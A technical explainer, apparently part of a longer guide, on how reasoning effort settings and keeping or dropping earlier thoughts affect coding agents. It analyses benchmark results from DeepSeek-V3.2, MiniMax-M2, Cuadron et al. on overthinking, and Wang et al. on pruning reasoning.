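Claude models from version 4.7 onwards use effort levels and don't accept thinking budgets. The table summarizes how Claude thinks at each level, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, and the uses OpenAI recommends for the same level in its own models.

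| Effort | Claude's thinking | OpenAI's suggested uses |
|---|---|---|
| low | Minimal, and none on simple tasks | Coding that mostly carries out known steps |
| medium | Moderate, sometimes none on simple requests | Coding agents and most other work |
| high | Almost always, and deep on complex tasks | Complex debugging and planning |
| xhigh | Always, with extended exploration | Code review and hard coding tasks, if tests show a clear benefit |
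| max | Always, with no limit on depth | The most complex tasks, after comparison with xhigh |

A setting with the same name may not mean the same amount of thinking at Anthropic and OpenAI. The defaults also differ, since Claude's is high and OpenAI's is medium for GPT-5.6 and several GPT-6 models. Two agents at default settings may therefore do quite different amounts of thinking.

An effort level does not cap the number of tokens. OpenAI says its models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a response. If the developer sets an output limit and the model reaches it while still thinking, the response ends, possibly without an action, but the developer still pays for the tokens. OpenAI recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

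With adaptive thinking, the model decides on each request whether to think and for how long. A harness sends a new request after every tool result, so the model makes this decision at each step. In the `page_count` example, it might issue the search command immediately and think only after the test of the empty list fails. The effort level changes how likely the model is to think, and at low effort it may skip thinking on easy steps.

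### Thinking on and off in DeepSeek-V3.2

The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI tested both modes of one of its models on several agent benchmarks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports the scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Thinking off | Thinking on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.1 | 73.1 | +1.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 68.9 | 70.2 | +1.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.1 | 46.4 | +9.3 |
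| τ²-bench | 77.2 | 80.3 | +3.1 |
| MCP-Universe | 38.6 | 45.9 | +7.3 |
| MCP-Mark | 26.5 | 38.0 | +11.5 |
| Tool-Decathlon | 25.6 | 35.2 | +9.6 |

SWE-bench Multilingual takes its issues from projects in several programming languages, and τ²-bench is a later version of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. In the last three benchmarks, the agent uses tools to work with outside services and applications.

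With thinking, the model solved five more of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-AI also ran it in other harnesses and without thinking, and all of these scores fell between 72% and 74%, so the choice of harness may have mattered as much as the thinking. On Terminal-Bench, the model solved about eight more of the 89 tasks with thinking, though some of that gain could be chance. However, it scored higher with thinking on all seven benchmarks, which would happen only once in 128 times if thinking made no difference and each result were a coin toss.

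Familiarity may explain why the gains differ so much. DeepSeek-AI trained the model on 24,667 coding-agent tasks that it built from GitHub issues and their fixes, much as SWE-bench was built. During reinforcement learning, the model did not see the environments or tools of the last four benchmarks, three of which show large gains. Perhaps a model that has practiced a kind of work thousands of times can go straight to a reasonable action, but has to reason about an unfamiliar tool. Memorized fixes could also have narrowed the gap by raising both SWE-bench scores. DeepSeek-AI's results can't separate these explanations.

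The comparison shows what a user gains by turning thinking on, which is not quite the same as what the thoughts contribute. DeepSeek-AI trained the model for both modes, using different models to generate the examples for each, so it had practice working without long reasoning. An agent with native thinking off can also write a sentence or two of ordinary text before a tool call. Both would make the gap smaller than it would be if all reasoning were removed from a model that depended on it.

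The scores with thinking on and off also have to come from the same harness. The thinking score on Terminal-Bench comes from Claude Code, because the model's thinking mode did not work properly with Terminus, the benchmark's own harness. With thinking off, the model scored 39.3% in Terminus and 37.1% in Claude Code. Comparing the thinking score with the Terminus result would therefore show a gain of 7.1 points, instead of the 9.3-point gain within Claude Code.

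More thinking seems to help reliably when the model can't run anything. DeepSeek-AI also trained a variant called Speciale, with a weaker penalty for long answers. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Speciale scored 88.7% with about 27,000 tokens per problem, compared with 83.3% and 16,000 tokens for the standard model. On Codeforces competition problems, its rating was 2701, compared with 2386 for the standard model, and it used almost twice as many tokens. But Speciale also had different training data, so the extra thinking may not account for the whole improvement.

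Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models get better at reasoning without writing anything down as their pretraining improves. This suggests that stronger models will need written thoughts for fewer of the easier steps.

### Redundant checking

Thinking can also lead an agent to do unnecessary work. DeepSeek-AI reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 often checked its work repeatedly without need, which made its trajectories very long. Many runs exceeded the model's limit of 128,000 tokens, particularly on the MCP-Mark tasks that involve GitHub or controlling a web browser. DeepSeek-AI says this lowered the model's scores.

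In the `page_count` example, the equivalent would be rerunning the seven tests after they had all passed, then working through the formula by hand for inputs they already cover. Each check is reasonable by itself, but neither changes the code, and both use context that the agent may need later. The model still scored 11.5 points higher on MCP-Mark with thinking than without. The gap might have been larger if fewer runs had filled the context.

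Lowering the effort setting could reduce checking, but it may also cut the thinking that finds the bug. A more targeted option is to tell the agent when to stop, for instance after the tests pass and it has compared the patch with the issue once. The persistent plan that Fan and colleagues tested also reduced checking by their two strongest models.

### How Cuadron and colleagues measured overthinking

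Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied agents with the opposite problem, which relied on their own predictions when they should have checked the result of an action. They ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified in the harness OpenHands and collected about 4,000 trajectories. They looked for three patterns:

- analysis paralysis, in which the agent keeps making plans but hardly carries them out;
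- rogue actions, in which it issues several dependent actions at once without waiting to see whether the first one worked;
- premature disengagement, in which it stops because it expects its solution to work, or because it expects to fail, without checking.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each trajectory and scored it from 0 to 10, with a higher score meaning more of this behavior. The researchers did not tell it whether the run had succeeded. They also kept the word "overthinking" out of the instructions so the model would not apply its own definition. Four experts scored 20 of the trajectories by hand, and their scores agreed closely with the model's.

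Models with higher average scores resolved fewer issues. Each additional point in the score was associated with a resolve rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 percentage points lower among the others. Reasoning models had an average score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for the others.

The score does not measure how much an agent thinks, so this result does not show that agents should think less. OpenAI o1's reasoning was hidden, so the judge could assess only its actions. An agent can also take a rogue action without thinking. If it edits `page_count`, runs the tests and submits in a single output, assuming that everything will pass, it would get a high score even if it had written nothing beforehand. Conversely, the scoring instructions give an agent that keeps retrying similar settings, but waits for feedback each time, as an example of a score of 0, even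 though such an agent may be making no progress.

At high effort, o1 used more reasoning tokens than at low effort but had a slightly lower overthinking score, 2.43 compared with 2.77. (The paper's text describes the low-effort score as 35% higher, but these averages imply about 14%.) At high effort, o1 also resolved more issues, 29.1% compared with 21.0%, but it cost $1,400 instead of $400.

The way o1 issued its actions mattered even more than its reasoning effort. Cuadron and colleagues let it use native function calling, in which the model makes structured tool calls that its provider trained it to produce. At high effort, its resolve rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%, and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. They doubt that function calling explains the whole gain, because it raised o1's score on a separate tool-use benchmark only from 36% to 41%. Still, a builder whose agent issues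 several actions at once should probably check the action format before lowering the effort.

### Choosing the run with the lower score

Cuadron and colleagues also ran o1 twice at low effort on each task and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score. This resolved 27.3% of the tasks for $800. A single low-effort run resolved 21.0%, and a high-effort run resolved 29.1% for $1,400. Choosing among three low-effort attempts the same way resolved 30.3% for $1,200.

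The improvement over one low-effort run is substantial. The differences from the high-effort run are small enough to be chance, so the safer conclusion is that two or three low-effort attempts did about as well as one high-effort attempt. The costs are simple multiples of $400, so they do not seem to include the cost of having Claude read every trajectory.

The method discards bad runs rather than preventing them. When a judge detects that an agent gave up or submitted without testing, that is good evidence the run will fail, whatever caused the behavior. Simply checking whether the agent ran the tests before submitting might capture some of the same benefit with almost no compute, but the researchers did not compare the two.

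For each problem in the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, DeepSeek-AI generated 500 solutions with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, removed those that failed the sample tests or had other obvious faults, and submitted the 50 with the longest thinking. The model reached a gold-medal score. DeepSeek-AI does not compare this rule with random selection, so the result doesn't show that the solutions with longer thinking were better. The rule is compatible with the earlier one, though it sounds like the opposite, because an agent can think for a long time and still check its work.

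### Why failed runs may contain more thinking

Even a score that did measure the amount of thinking could be higher in failed runs without the thinking having caused the failures, because models think more on hard tasks and also fail them more often. The invented figures below show how misleading this correlation can be.

| | Long thinking | Short thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks resolved | 18 of 20 (90%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
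| Hard tasks resolved | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All tasks resolved | 50 of 100 (50%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

Long thinking helps on both easy and hard tasks, but in the totals it appears to lower success by 24 points. This is because the agent thinks at length mainly on hard tasks, so the long-thinking column contains most of the likely failures. Adaptive thinking makes this problem worse when studying logs, because the provider has designed the model to think more when a task looks difficult.

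Differences between models can produce the same effect. Cuadron and colleagues found that smaller models in the Qwen2.5 family, and in a family trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, tended to have higher overthinking scores. Smaller models would probably resolve fewer issues anyway, so the strong relationship between a model's overthinking score and its resolve rate may partly reflect how capable the model is.

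The selection experiment compares runs of the same model on the same task. Attempts with lower scores still succeeded more often, so task difficulty and model size cannot explain the whole relationship. But the direction of cause remains unclear. An agent that misunderstands the bug early on may run into confusing errors, write longer and longer plans, and then give up. In that case, the paralysis would be a symptom of the misunderstanding, and making the agent plan less would not correct it.

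Changing the amount of thinking while keeping the model and tasks the same gives a clearer answer. More effort helped o1, and turning thinking on helped DeepSeek-V3.2, though only slightly on bug fixes. In *Second Thought*'s tests, making DeepSeek-V4-Flash think longer hardly changed how many tasks it resolved. More thinking did not lower success on coding tasks in any of these experiments. The results suggest that the main risks of a high setting are paying for thinking that doesn't help and filling the context.

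### Planning at every step or only at some

An agent could do the right amount of thinking in total but distribute it badly across steps. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested how often an agent should stop to make a plan, using two non-coding tasks. One was Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, where the agent has to gather materials, make tools and survive. In the other, the agent had to find its way through a network of points while seeing only those nearby.

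In one study, researchers prompted Llama-3.3-70B to write a new plan at every step, every second step, every fourth step and so on, or never, and ran each version 100 times. In both environments, the agent did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency. Planning at every step used the most tokens but gave worse results than planning less often. In the network task, the agent that always planned also retraced its path the most, which suggests it kept switching plans. The researchers saw the same general pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in a set of text games.

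Their explanation treats a new plan as an investment. If $V(c_t, p)$ is the reward the agent can expect from context $c_t$ when it follows plan $p$, it should replace its old plan only when

$$V(c_t, p_{\text{new}}) - V(c_t, p_{\text{old}}) > C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}.$$

The first two costs are the tokens and the delay. The last is the harm from switching plans too often, which Paglieri and colleagues write as

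$$C_{\text{noise}} = k f (1 - Q),$$

where $f$ is how often the agent plans, $Q$ is the average quality of its plans, and $k$ is a constant. With a quality of 0.6, planning at every step gives a cost of $0.4k$, and planning every fourth step gives $0.1k$. An old plan gradually becomes less useful, though, especially after a surprising observation, so planning too rarely is also costly. The researchers use the formula to explain their results and do not measure $k$ or $Q$.

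The idea seems likely to apply to coding agents, but the best frequency may be quite different. An agent in Crafter can waste many moves by walking towards one goal and then another. A coding agent that changes its plan after reading a file often loses little, because the file's contents are still in its context. It loses more by changing its plan halfway through a large edit. A fixed interval also seems a poor fit for debugging, where the most useful time to reconsider is after an unexpected test result, which can come at any step.

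Paglieri and colleagues call ReAct an always-plan method, but in ALFWorld, where ReAct did best, the model produced thoughts only occasionally. The two studies' findings are therefore more consistent than this description suggests.

Getting a model to choose well when to plan was harder. When Paglieri and colleagues told their models to plan only when necessary, the models usually planned at every step or never. Training worked better than prompting. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B play Crafter while planning at varied intervals, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate 1,024 of these games, including both the plans and the steps without them. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded progress in the game and could penalize the model for the tokens in its plans.

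The small model did slightly better than the 70-billion-parameter model it had learned from, with an average reward of 0.387 compared with 0.379, while writing 85% fewer tokens. It also beat a model trained on the same sequences of actions with the plans removed. Without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning with planning gave worse results than reinforcement learning without planning. After both stages, a higher penalty for planning made a model plan less without hurting its results much, so it may have learned to do some of the planning without writing it down.

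### Changing the amount of thinking during a run

A builder might want the agent to think hard after a failed test but not before listing a directory. Changing the effort level from step to step is an expensive way to do this with Claude. Anthropic places the effort setting in the text the model receives, so changing it prevents the provider from reusing its cached version of the conversation. In Anthropic's demonstration with the older token budgets, raising the budget from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens made the system reprocess 1,370 cached tokens. In a coding agent with 50,000 tokens of history, each change could require reprocessing nearly all of them.

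Anthropic suggests keeping one effort level for the whole conversation and adding a short instruction to the newest message when a step needs more or less thinking. This keeps the earlier part of the cache valid. "Please think hard before responding" encourages thinking, and "Answer directly without deliberating" discourages it. A harness could ask for more thinking whenever a test fails unexpectedly and let the model decide how much to think at other steps.

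Anthropic warns that the effect of such instructions can depend on their exact wording, and that discouraging thinking may lower quality. It recommends running a sample of real tasks with and without the instruction, and comparing how often the model thinks, how many tokens it uses and how good the results are. Such instructions may also work badly with other models. In DeepSeek-V3.2, a new user message removes the model's earlier thinking from the context, so a reminder sent as a user message after a failed test could erase the reasoning the agent needs to understand the failure.

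## Deciding which earlier reasoning to keep in the context

After an action has run, the harness can include the reasoning behind it in the model's context at every later step, include a shortened version, or keep only the action and its result. This choice is separate from how much the model reasons, since an agent may reason at length before each command even if the harness drops that reasoning afterward.

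*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company MiniMax, writes keeping and dropping as two ways of updating the history. Let $\mathcal{H}_t$ be the history at step $t$, with thought $r_t$, action $a_t$ and observation $o_t$, and let $\oplus$ mean "followed by". Then

$$\mathcal{H}_{t+1} = \mathcal{H}_t \oplus (r_t, a_t) \oplus o_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathcal{H}_{t+1}^{\text{drop}} = \mathcal{H}_t \oplus a_t \oplus o_t.$$

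Under the second rule, the agent still sees what it did and what the environment returned, but it loses its reasons and any conclusions that aren't evident from its actions. In the `page_count` example, it would have to work out again from the code and the output `3 3` that the function adds an extra page.

### What it costs to reread old thoughts

In a run of $n$ steps, the model rereads the thought from step $i$ at each of the $n-i$ steps that follow. With 50 steps and 400 tokens of thought at each, that comes to

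$$400 \times (49 + 48 + \cdots + 1) = 400 \times 1{,}225 = 490{,}000 \text{ tokens}.$$

The model writes only 20,000 tokens of thought in the whole run, so it rereads each token about 25 times on average. If each step adds 1,000 tokens in total, old thoughts make up 40% of the history the model rereads.

Caching makes rereading earlier thoughts much cheaper. Suppose a provider charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens and five times the normal input price for output. Rereading the thoughts then costs as much as 49,000 normal input tokens, while writing them costs as much as 100,000. Keeping every thought therefore raises the cost of thinking by about half.

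Dropping a thought can also cost money, because the model may have to write the same reasoning again. At these prices, keeping a 400-token thought from the middle of the run costs as much as 200 output tokens, so dropping it saves money only if the model writes fewer than 200 extra tokens to recover the lost reasoning.

When a harness removes a thought also matters, because a provider can reuse its cached work only up to the first change in the text. A harness that drops each thought as soon as the action has run leaves the older history untouched. Removing one 400-token thought from near the start of a 40,000-token history makes the provider process almost all of it again. At the prices above, that costs the equivalent of about 36,000 input tokens and saves the equivalent of 40 at each later step. A harness that removed all forty thoughts at once would recover the cost after about 13 more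 steps. Anthropic's *Context editing* confirms that clearing old thinking invalidates the cache from the first removal onward.

Context space is a concern mainly at high reasoning effort. Fifty thoughts of 400 tokens fit easily in a 128,000-token context, but fifty thoughts of 2,000 tokens would fill most of it.

### What providers keep

DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI all handle earlier thoughts differently after a new user message than after a tool result. The table shows what happens in each case.

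| Model | When a tool result arrives | When the user sends a new message |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kept | Discarded |
| Claude Opus 4.5, and most models from Claude 4.6 onwards | Kept | Kept |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models | Kept | Discarded |
| OpenAI's reasoning models, in documentation from the o3 period | Kept | May be discarded |

A typical benchmark run has one user message at the start and only tool results after it, so if the harness follows the provider's instructions, all earlier reasoning stays in the context throughout the run for all of these models. The differences appear when a developer adds another request, such as "now handle negative page sizes too".

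DeepSeek-AI's newer rule discards reasoning only when a user message arrives, and it always keeps the tool calls and their results. It replaced a stricter rule used with the earlier model R1, which discarded its reasoning as soon as a second round of messages arrived. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that applying the stricter rule to tool use wasted tokens, because the model had to reason through the whole problem again at every tool call.

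Anthropic treats a whole series of tool calls as one turn by the model. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that the API returns each thought as a "thinking block", with the full reasoning in encrypted form. Any readable text is only a summary. During a turn, the harness has to send every block back unmodified, so a developer using Claude can't shorten the reasoning. Anthropic offers a setting that clears older thinking, but it counts turns rather than steps and always keeps the thinking from at least the latest turn, so it removes nothing in a run with a single user message.

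OpenAI calls its equivalents reasoning items. When a harness returns the result of a function call, it must include every reasoning item since the last user message, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in a question on its developer forum, *Responses API Context Management*. The harness may leave out older items, which the model would not see anyway, according to another OpenAI guide quoted in the same post.

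Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that its API now also checks whether the instructions, tools and messages before a thinking block have changed since the model produced it. If they have, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to have the affected thinking blocks removed. The check is meant to stop other companies from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. It applies to all API accounts for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since August 31, 2026 for several other models. A harness that rewrites an old message to save space may lose all the thinking that came after it. Anthropic warns that removing blocks can significantly increase output tokens, presumably because the model reasons through the same points again.

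Switching models can also remove reasoning. A developer might have Claude Fable 5.1 diagnose a bug and then pass the conversation to the less expensive Claude Opus 5.5 for the edits. Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's thinking blocks, so the API omits them without returning an error. Opus 5.5 would see the diagnosis only if Fable 5.1 had put it in ordinary text or a file.

### Losing the reasoning by accident

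Many agents have run without their earlier thoughts because of a fault in the harness. A week after releasing its M2 model, MiniMax (2025) reported that users were often failing to send the model's reasoning back to it. The main cause was that OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface, which many other companies' models also support, has no standard way to return reasoning in a later request. Anthropic's interface has one, but many applications that used it with other companies' models left the reasoning out.

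Some harnesses cause the same problem by labelling tool results as user messages. DeepSeek-AI names Roo Code and Terminus as examples. With DeepSeek-V3.2, every tool result is then treated as a new request, so the earlier reasoning is deleted. DeepSeek-AI recommends turning thinking off in these harnesses.

These faults don't produce an error message. The agent still thinks before each action and completes some tasks, so a developer may blame the model for a poor score. OpenAI recommends its newer Responses interface for reasoning models. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that o3 and o4-mini can perform better with this interface because it can give them access to their previous reasoning.

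### MiniMax's comparison

MiniMax published scores for M2 on five benchmarks with earlier thoughts kept and dropped.

| Benchmark | Kept | Dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | +2.2 |
| Tau² (τ²-bench) | 87 | 64 | +23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | +12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | +7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | +6.0 |

BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and GAIA and xBench also require an agent to look up information and combine the results. M2 scored higher on all five benchmarks when its earlier thoughts were kept in the context, but the gain on SWE-bench Verified was by far the smallest.

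That gain amounts to 11 tasks out of 500. MiniMax doesn't report how many runs it made. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.7 points in the study by Shen and colleagues and 1.1 points in Anthropic's. If M2's scores varied as much and MiniMax ran each version once, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.6 points. A gain of 2.2 points then suggests a real improvement, but another pair of runs could easily show half or twice that gain.

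The Tau² result is far too large to be ordinary variation, but it may not cover the whole benchmark. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports an average of 76.9 for M2 across the benchmark's three categories, ten points below MiniMax's score. MiniMax may have used a single category or a different setup.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series*, published six months later, describes the ablation more precisely. The researchers removed the thinking from all earlier turns before each call to the model. They report that keeping it helped consistently, especially in web research and software engineering. They give no figures for this test, and the claim about software engineering conflicts with the earlier scores. The later test may have used longer programming tasks or a newer model, but without figures it isn't enough reason to dismiss the earlier 2.2-point difference.

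The same report shows that MiniMax does not always keep everything. In its evaluation on the web-search benchmarks, the harness dropped all the model's replies and tool results once the run had used 30% of the maximum context, which let a long search continue. MiniMax's case for keeping thoughts therefore applies while there is room for them.

*DeepTool* (2026), a study of models that solve problems with tools, also found that keeping earlier thoughts helped on all seven of its benchmarks. The improvement was 3.2% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems on which the model already did well. These results support the general direction of MiniMax's, but they don't show whether keeping thoughts helps with work in repositories.

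### Why coding may gain least

A coding agent leaves much of its reasoning in the repository. When it decides that an empty list needs one page, it writes `max(1, ...)` into the function. If that reasoning is dropped from the context, the agent can still see the edit, the failed test that led to it and the passing tests afterwards. A web-search agent may rule out a candidate because a page gives the wrong birth year, but its next action is another search, which doesn't record that conclusion. A customer-service agent may work out which clause of a policy applies to a customer without that conclusion appearing in the database or the conversation.

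SWE-bench Verified could also mask a benefit from keeping earlier reasoning, because an agent needs little of that reasoning if its model memorized the fix during training. Many of the benchmark's tasks are also short, so there may not be much reasoning to lose.

MiniMax designed M2 to work with its earlier thoughts in the context, so a history without them is unfamiliar input. That unfamiliarity may also explain some of the loss on Tau² and BrowseComp, and it may reduce M2's performance less in coding. A model trained on histories without earlier thoughts might lose much less. MiniMax's comparison can't separate the effect of losing the information from the effect of an unfamiliar format.

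Old thoughts can also do harm. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, some models made more errors when the history contained wrong answers. A confident but mistaken diagnosis from step 5 might similarly mislead an agent at step 30. If so, the average effect of keeping thoughts includes both runs where they help and runs where they mislead.

### Pruning the predictable parts

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, tested a middle course that keeps part of each thought. (This is a different group from the one that developed CodeAct.) The agent was DeepSeek-V4-Flash at high effort. After each step, the harness shortened the new thought as follows:

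1. It split the thought into blocks wherever there was a blank line.
2. A second model, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, read the history and the new step. For each token in the thought, it estimated how predictable that token was from everything before it.
3. The harness averaged these values over each block and replaced the most predictable 80% of the blocks with a short marker.
4. It kept the shortened thought in the history for the rest of the run, and left all actions and results unchanged.

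The measure of predictability is entropy. If the second model gives each possible next token $v$ a probability $p(v)$, the entropy at that position is

$$h = -\sum_v p(v) \log_2 p(v).$$

Token entropy is 0 when one token is certain and 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely. A block such as "Now I'll rerun the tests" usually scores low, and a new idea about the cause of a bug usually scores higher. The method's rationale is that an agent can do without text it could have predicted.

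However, predictable text can still be useful. A sentence that repeats a requirement from 30,000 tokens earlier may be easy to predict because the requirement is in the history, but repeating it may keep the agent from forgetting it. The harness also rounded down the number of blocks to remove, so it removed four out of five, one out of two, and none from a thought with a single block. If the history exceeded 42,000 tokens, the second model could not read it and the harness left the new thought whole. In long runs, the method may therefore have stopped removing text in the later steps.

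Wang and colleagues ran the agent on the 260 tasks of WorkBuddyBench, which cover four areas of work. The average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.699 to 0.718. The table gives the scores multiplied by 100.

| Area | Tasks | Full history | Pruned | Tasks better / equal / worse | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80 | 77.0 | 70.6 | 16 / 40 / 24 | +6% |
| Office | 50 | 81.8 | 77.6 | 16 / 8 / 26 | −3% |
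| Security | 60 | 47.8 | 70.7 | 39 / 9 / 12 | −35% |
| Web | 70 | 72.1 | 69.9 | 31 / 19 / 20 | −37% |
| All | 260 | 69.9 | 71.8 | 102 / 76 / 82 | −25% |

Security accounts for the entire rise. On the other 200 tasks, the average fell from 76.5 to 72.1. Code fell the most and was the only area where pruning increased token use. On code tasks, the agent read 6% more tokens and wrote 16% more, possibly because it had to reconstruct reasoning it had lost.

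The fall in Code is not conclusive. The agent did worse on 24 tasks and better on 16, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 27% of the time if pruning made no difference. But the results show no sign that pruning saves money on code, which was one of the reasons for doing it.

### Deleting everything

Wang and colleagues used a fixed set of 80 tasks, 20 from each area, to compare several ways of removing thoughts. The random methods deleted individual tokens, which left gaps in the middle of sentences.

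| What the harness removed | Code | Security | All four areas | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.1 | 44.2 | 62.7 | 3.00M |
| Most predictable 80% of blocks | 63.9 | 72.0 | 73.8 | 2.49M |
| All past thinking | 69.2 | 67.4 | 71.8 | 1.11M |
| Random 5% of tokens | 59.8 | 64.2 | 68.0 | 1.40M |
| Random 10% | 55.1 | 71.9 | 67.6 | 1.19M |
| Random 20% | 67.2 | 64.8 | 67.6 | 1.69M |
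| Random 40% | 61.4 | 61.4 | 67.6 | 1.47M |

The agent scored the same on Code with all past thinking deleted as with the full history, and its total token use across the four areas fell by 63%. This is the same comparison that MiniMax made, and on its face the result suggests that a coding agent can discard its past reasoning without performing worse.

Twenty tasks are too few to support that conclusion, because each one is worth five points. The rest of the column shows how unstable the scores are. Deleting a random 10% of the tokens lowered the Code score by 14 points, while deleting 20% lowered it by only 2. Broken sentences might confuse an agent more than missing ones, but that would not explain why deleting 10% lowered the score more than deleting 40%. This test could not detect a loss as small as MiniMax's 2.2 points.

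Removing a random 5% of tokens raised the Security score by 20 points, almost as much as removing everything. Such a small deletion seems unlikely to free an agent from misleading reasoning. More likely, something went wrong in the unmodified runs that any change to the history happened to prevent, although Wang and colleagues don't identify a cause. Until someone does, the rise in the overall average is poor evidence that forgetting improves an agent.

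Deleting more did not consistently save more tokens either. A random 10% deletion reduced input tokens by 61%, compared with 44% for a 20% deletion and 64% for deleting everything. Wang and colleagues call this trajectory amplification, in which a small change to the history can alter the next action, then its result, and eventually the length of the run. On a separate set of 40 tasks, their pruning method increased total token use by 7%. A builder therefore has to measure the saving over complete runs rather than estimate it from the number of tokens removed.

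### Removing thoughts from a fixed point in a run

Wang and colleagues also continued runs from saved intermediate states, changing only which thoughts the agent could see. This removes variation from earlier in the run. The first test started from a state in an Office task, not a coding task, and used a rule-based score.

| Thoughts the agent could see | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.872 |
| Only the latest | 0.872 |
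| All except the latest | 0.760 |
| None | 0.675 |

When the agent kept its latest thought, keeping the older ones as well did not measurably improve its score. Without the latest thought, it scored 0.760 with the older ones and 0.675 with none, so the older thoughts recovered some of the loss. Perhaps each thought repeated the useful conclusions of the previous ones, so the latest served as a summary.

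The size of the effect is uncertain. In another test from an intermediate Office state, with the same starting score, deleting every thought lowered the score only to 0.815. The agent wrote 7,491 tokens of new reasoning in that test instead of 1,817, so it apparently worked out again much of what it had lost. Judging by average request counts such as 5.33, the test probably used about three runs per condition, so results could differ widely between repeats.

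For code, by contrast, clearing the agent's thoughts after it had written the relevant code to disk left the score unchanged at 0.759, but its new reasoning rose from 1,289 tokens to 3,222. The file held enough for the agent to finish equally well, but the agent needed the extra tokens to work out what the code was for and what remained to be done.

Another test hid an error message that the agent had already seen. In all nine runs with the message visible, the agent went straight to editing the file. In all nine runs with it hidden, the agent first ran another command and got the same error. An agent can recover this kind of information by running a command, but it can't recover a judgement it made at step 12 that way.

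### Does a thought matter only while its conclusion exists nowhere else?

Wang and colleagues propose that old reasoning is valuable mainly while it is the only reliable record of something the agent has worked out. Once the conclusion is in a file, a test or a command's output, the agent can do without the thought. They also state a formal condition for this. Let $Z$ be everything the agent can still see and $W$ the reasoning the harness removes. If

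$$\pi(a \mid Z, W) = \pi(a \mid Z)$$

for every action $a$ at every point the agent could reach, removing $W$ has no effect on its actions or its final score. The condition demands more than that $Z$ contain the conclusion. The model must also find and use it as readily as it would have used the thought, which the agent with code on disk did not, since it wrote two and a half times as much new reasoning.

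To test the idea on ordinary runs, the researchers examined 265 points where the harness was about to remove a thought. At 52 of them, the thought contained a conclusion recorded nowhere else. The agent later replanned, repeated a derivation or reasoned further in 67% of these cases, compared with 36% of the others. When they compared points within the same task, the difference shrank to 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 37). Unrecorded conclusions are probably more common early in a run, when the agent has more work left and will reason more anyway. This could explain some of the remaining difference.

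The proposal fits MiniMax's results well, since it predicts a large loss in customer service and web search, where conclusions mostly stay in the thoughts, and a small loss in programming. It also fits the equal Code scores that Wang and colleagues found after deleting all past thinking.

Their other scores fit less well with the proposal that coding agents keep their conclusions in files. If that were right, pruning should have hurt Code least, but on the full benchmark it hurt Code most and Web tasks only slightly. The proposal also can't explain why, on the 80-task set, removing most of each thought gave a lower Code score than removing all of it. The leftover fragments or the small number of tasks could be responsible, but the proposal has not been tested much if every conflicting result is attributed to noise.

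The proposal seems right about individual thoughts but too coarse when applied to whole benchmarks. Before the first edit in a bug fix, almost none of the agent's conclusions are in the repository. If the agent has read the parser and decided that it is fine, no file or test records that conclusion, so the agent may read the parser again if the harness drops the thought. The same thought is much less useful once the agent has made the edit and a test has passed.

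This gives a more useful prediction, that dropping thoughts should do more damage before the first edit than after a passing test. Neither MiniMax nor Wang and colleagues report their coding results in a way that tests this. A developer with an open model could test it cheaply by comparing a harness that drops thoughts throughout with one that starts dropping them only after the first edit passes a test.

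### What to keep in practice

For a single coding task, keeping every thought is the sensible default. MiniMax measured a gain of only about two points on SWE-bench Verified, but caching makes old thoughts cheap to process again, and an agent that loses them tends to write more. The tool-call rules for Claude and OpenAI's models require keeping the thoughts anyway. The first thing to check is whether the harness returns them, particularly if it uses Chat Completions or sends tool results as user messages.

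When the context is filling up, it is usually better to cut old tool output than old thoughts, which is why Fan and colleagues' harness removed or summarized old tool output. Anthropic's optional tool-result clearing starts by default at 100,000 input tokens and keeps only the three most recent calls and their results. The remaining thoughts then become more important, because once the harness has removed a file's contents, the sentence "the parser is fine" may be the only evidence that the agent read the file.

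An agent that must discard both should first write its conclusions somewhere that won't be cleared. A failed test or a code comment is enough for a decision about the code, but rejected explanations need a separate note. Anthropic's default instructions for summarizing a long conversation include recording which approaches didn't work and why. The agent can also save these notes to a file before the harness clears anything.

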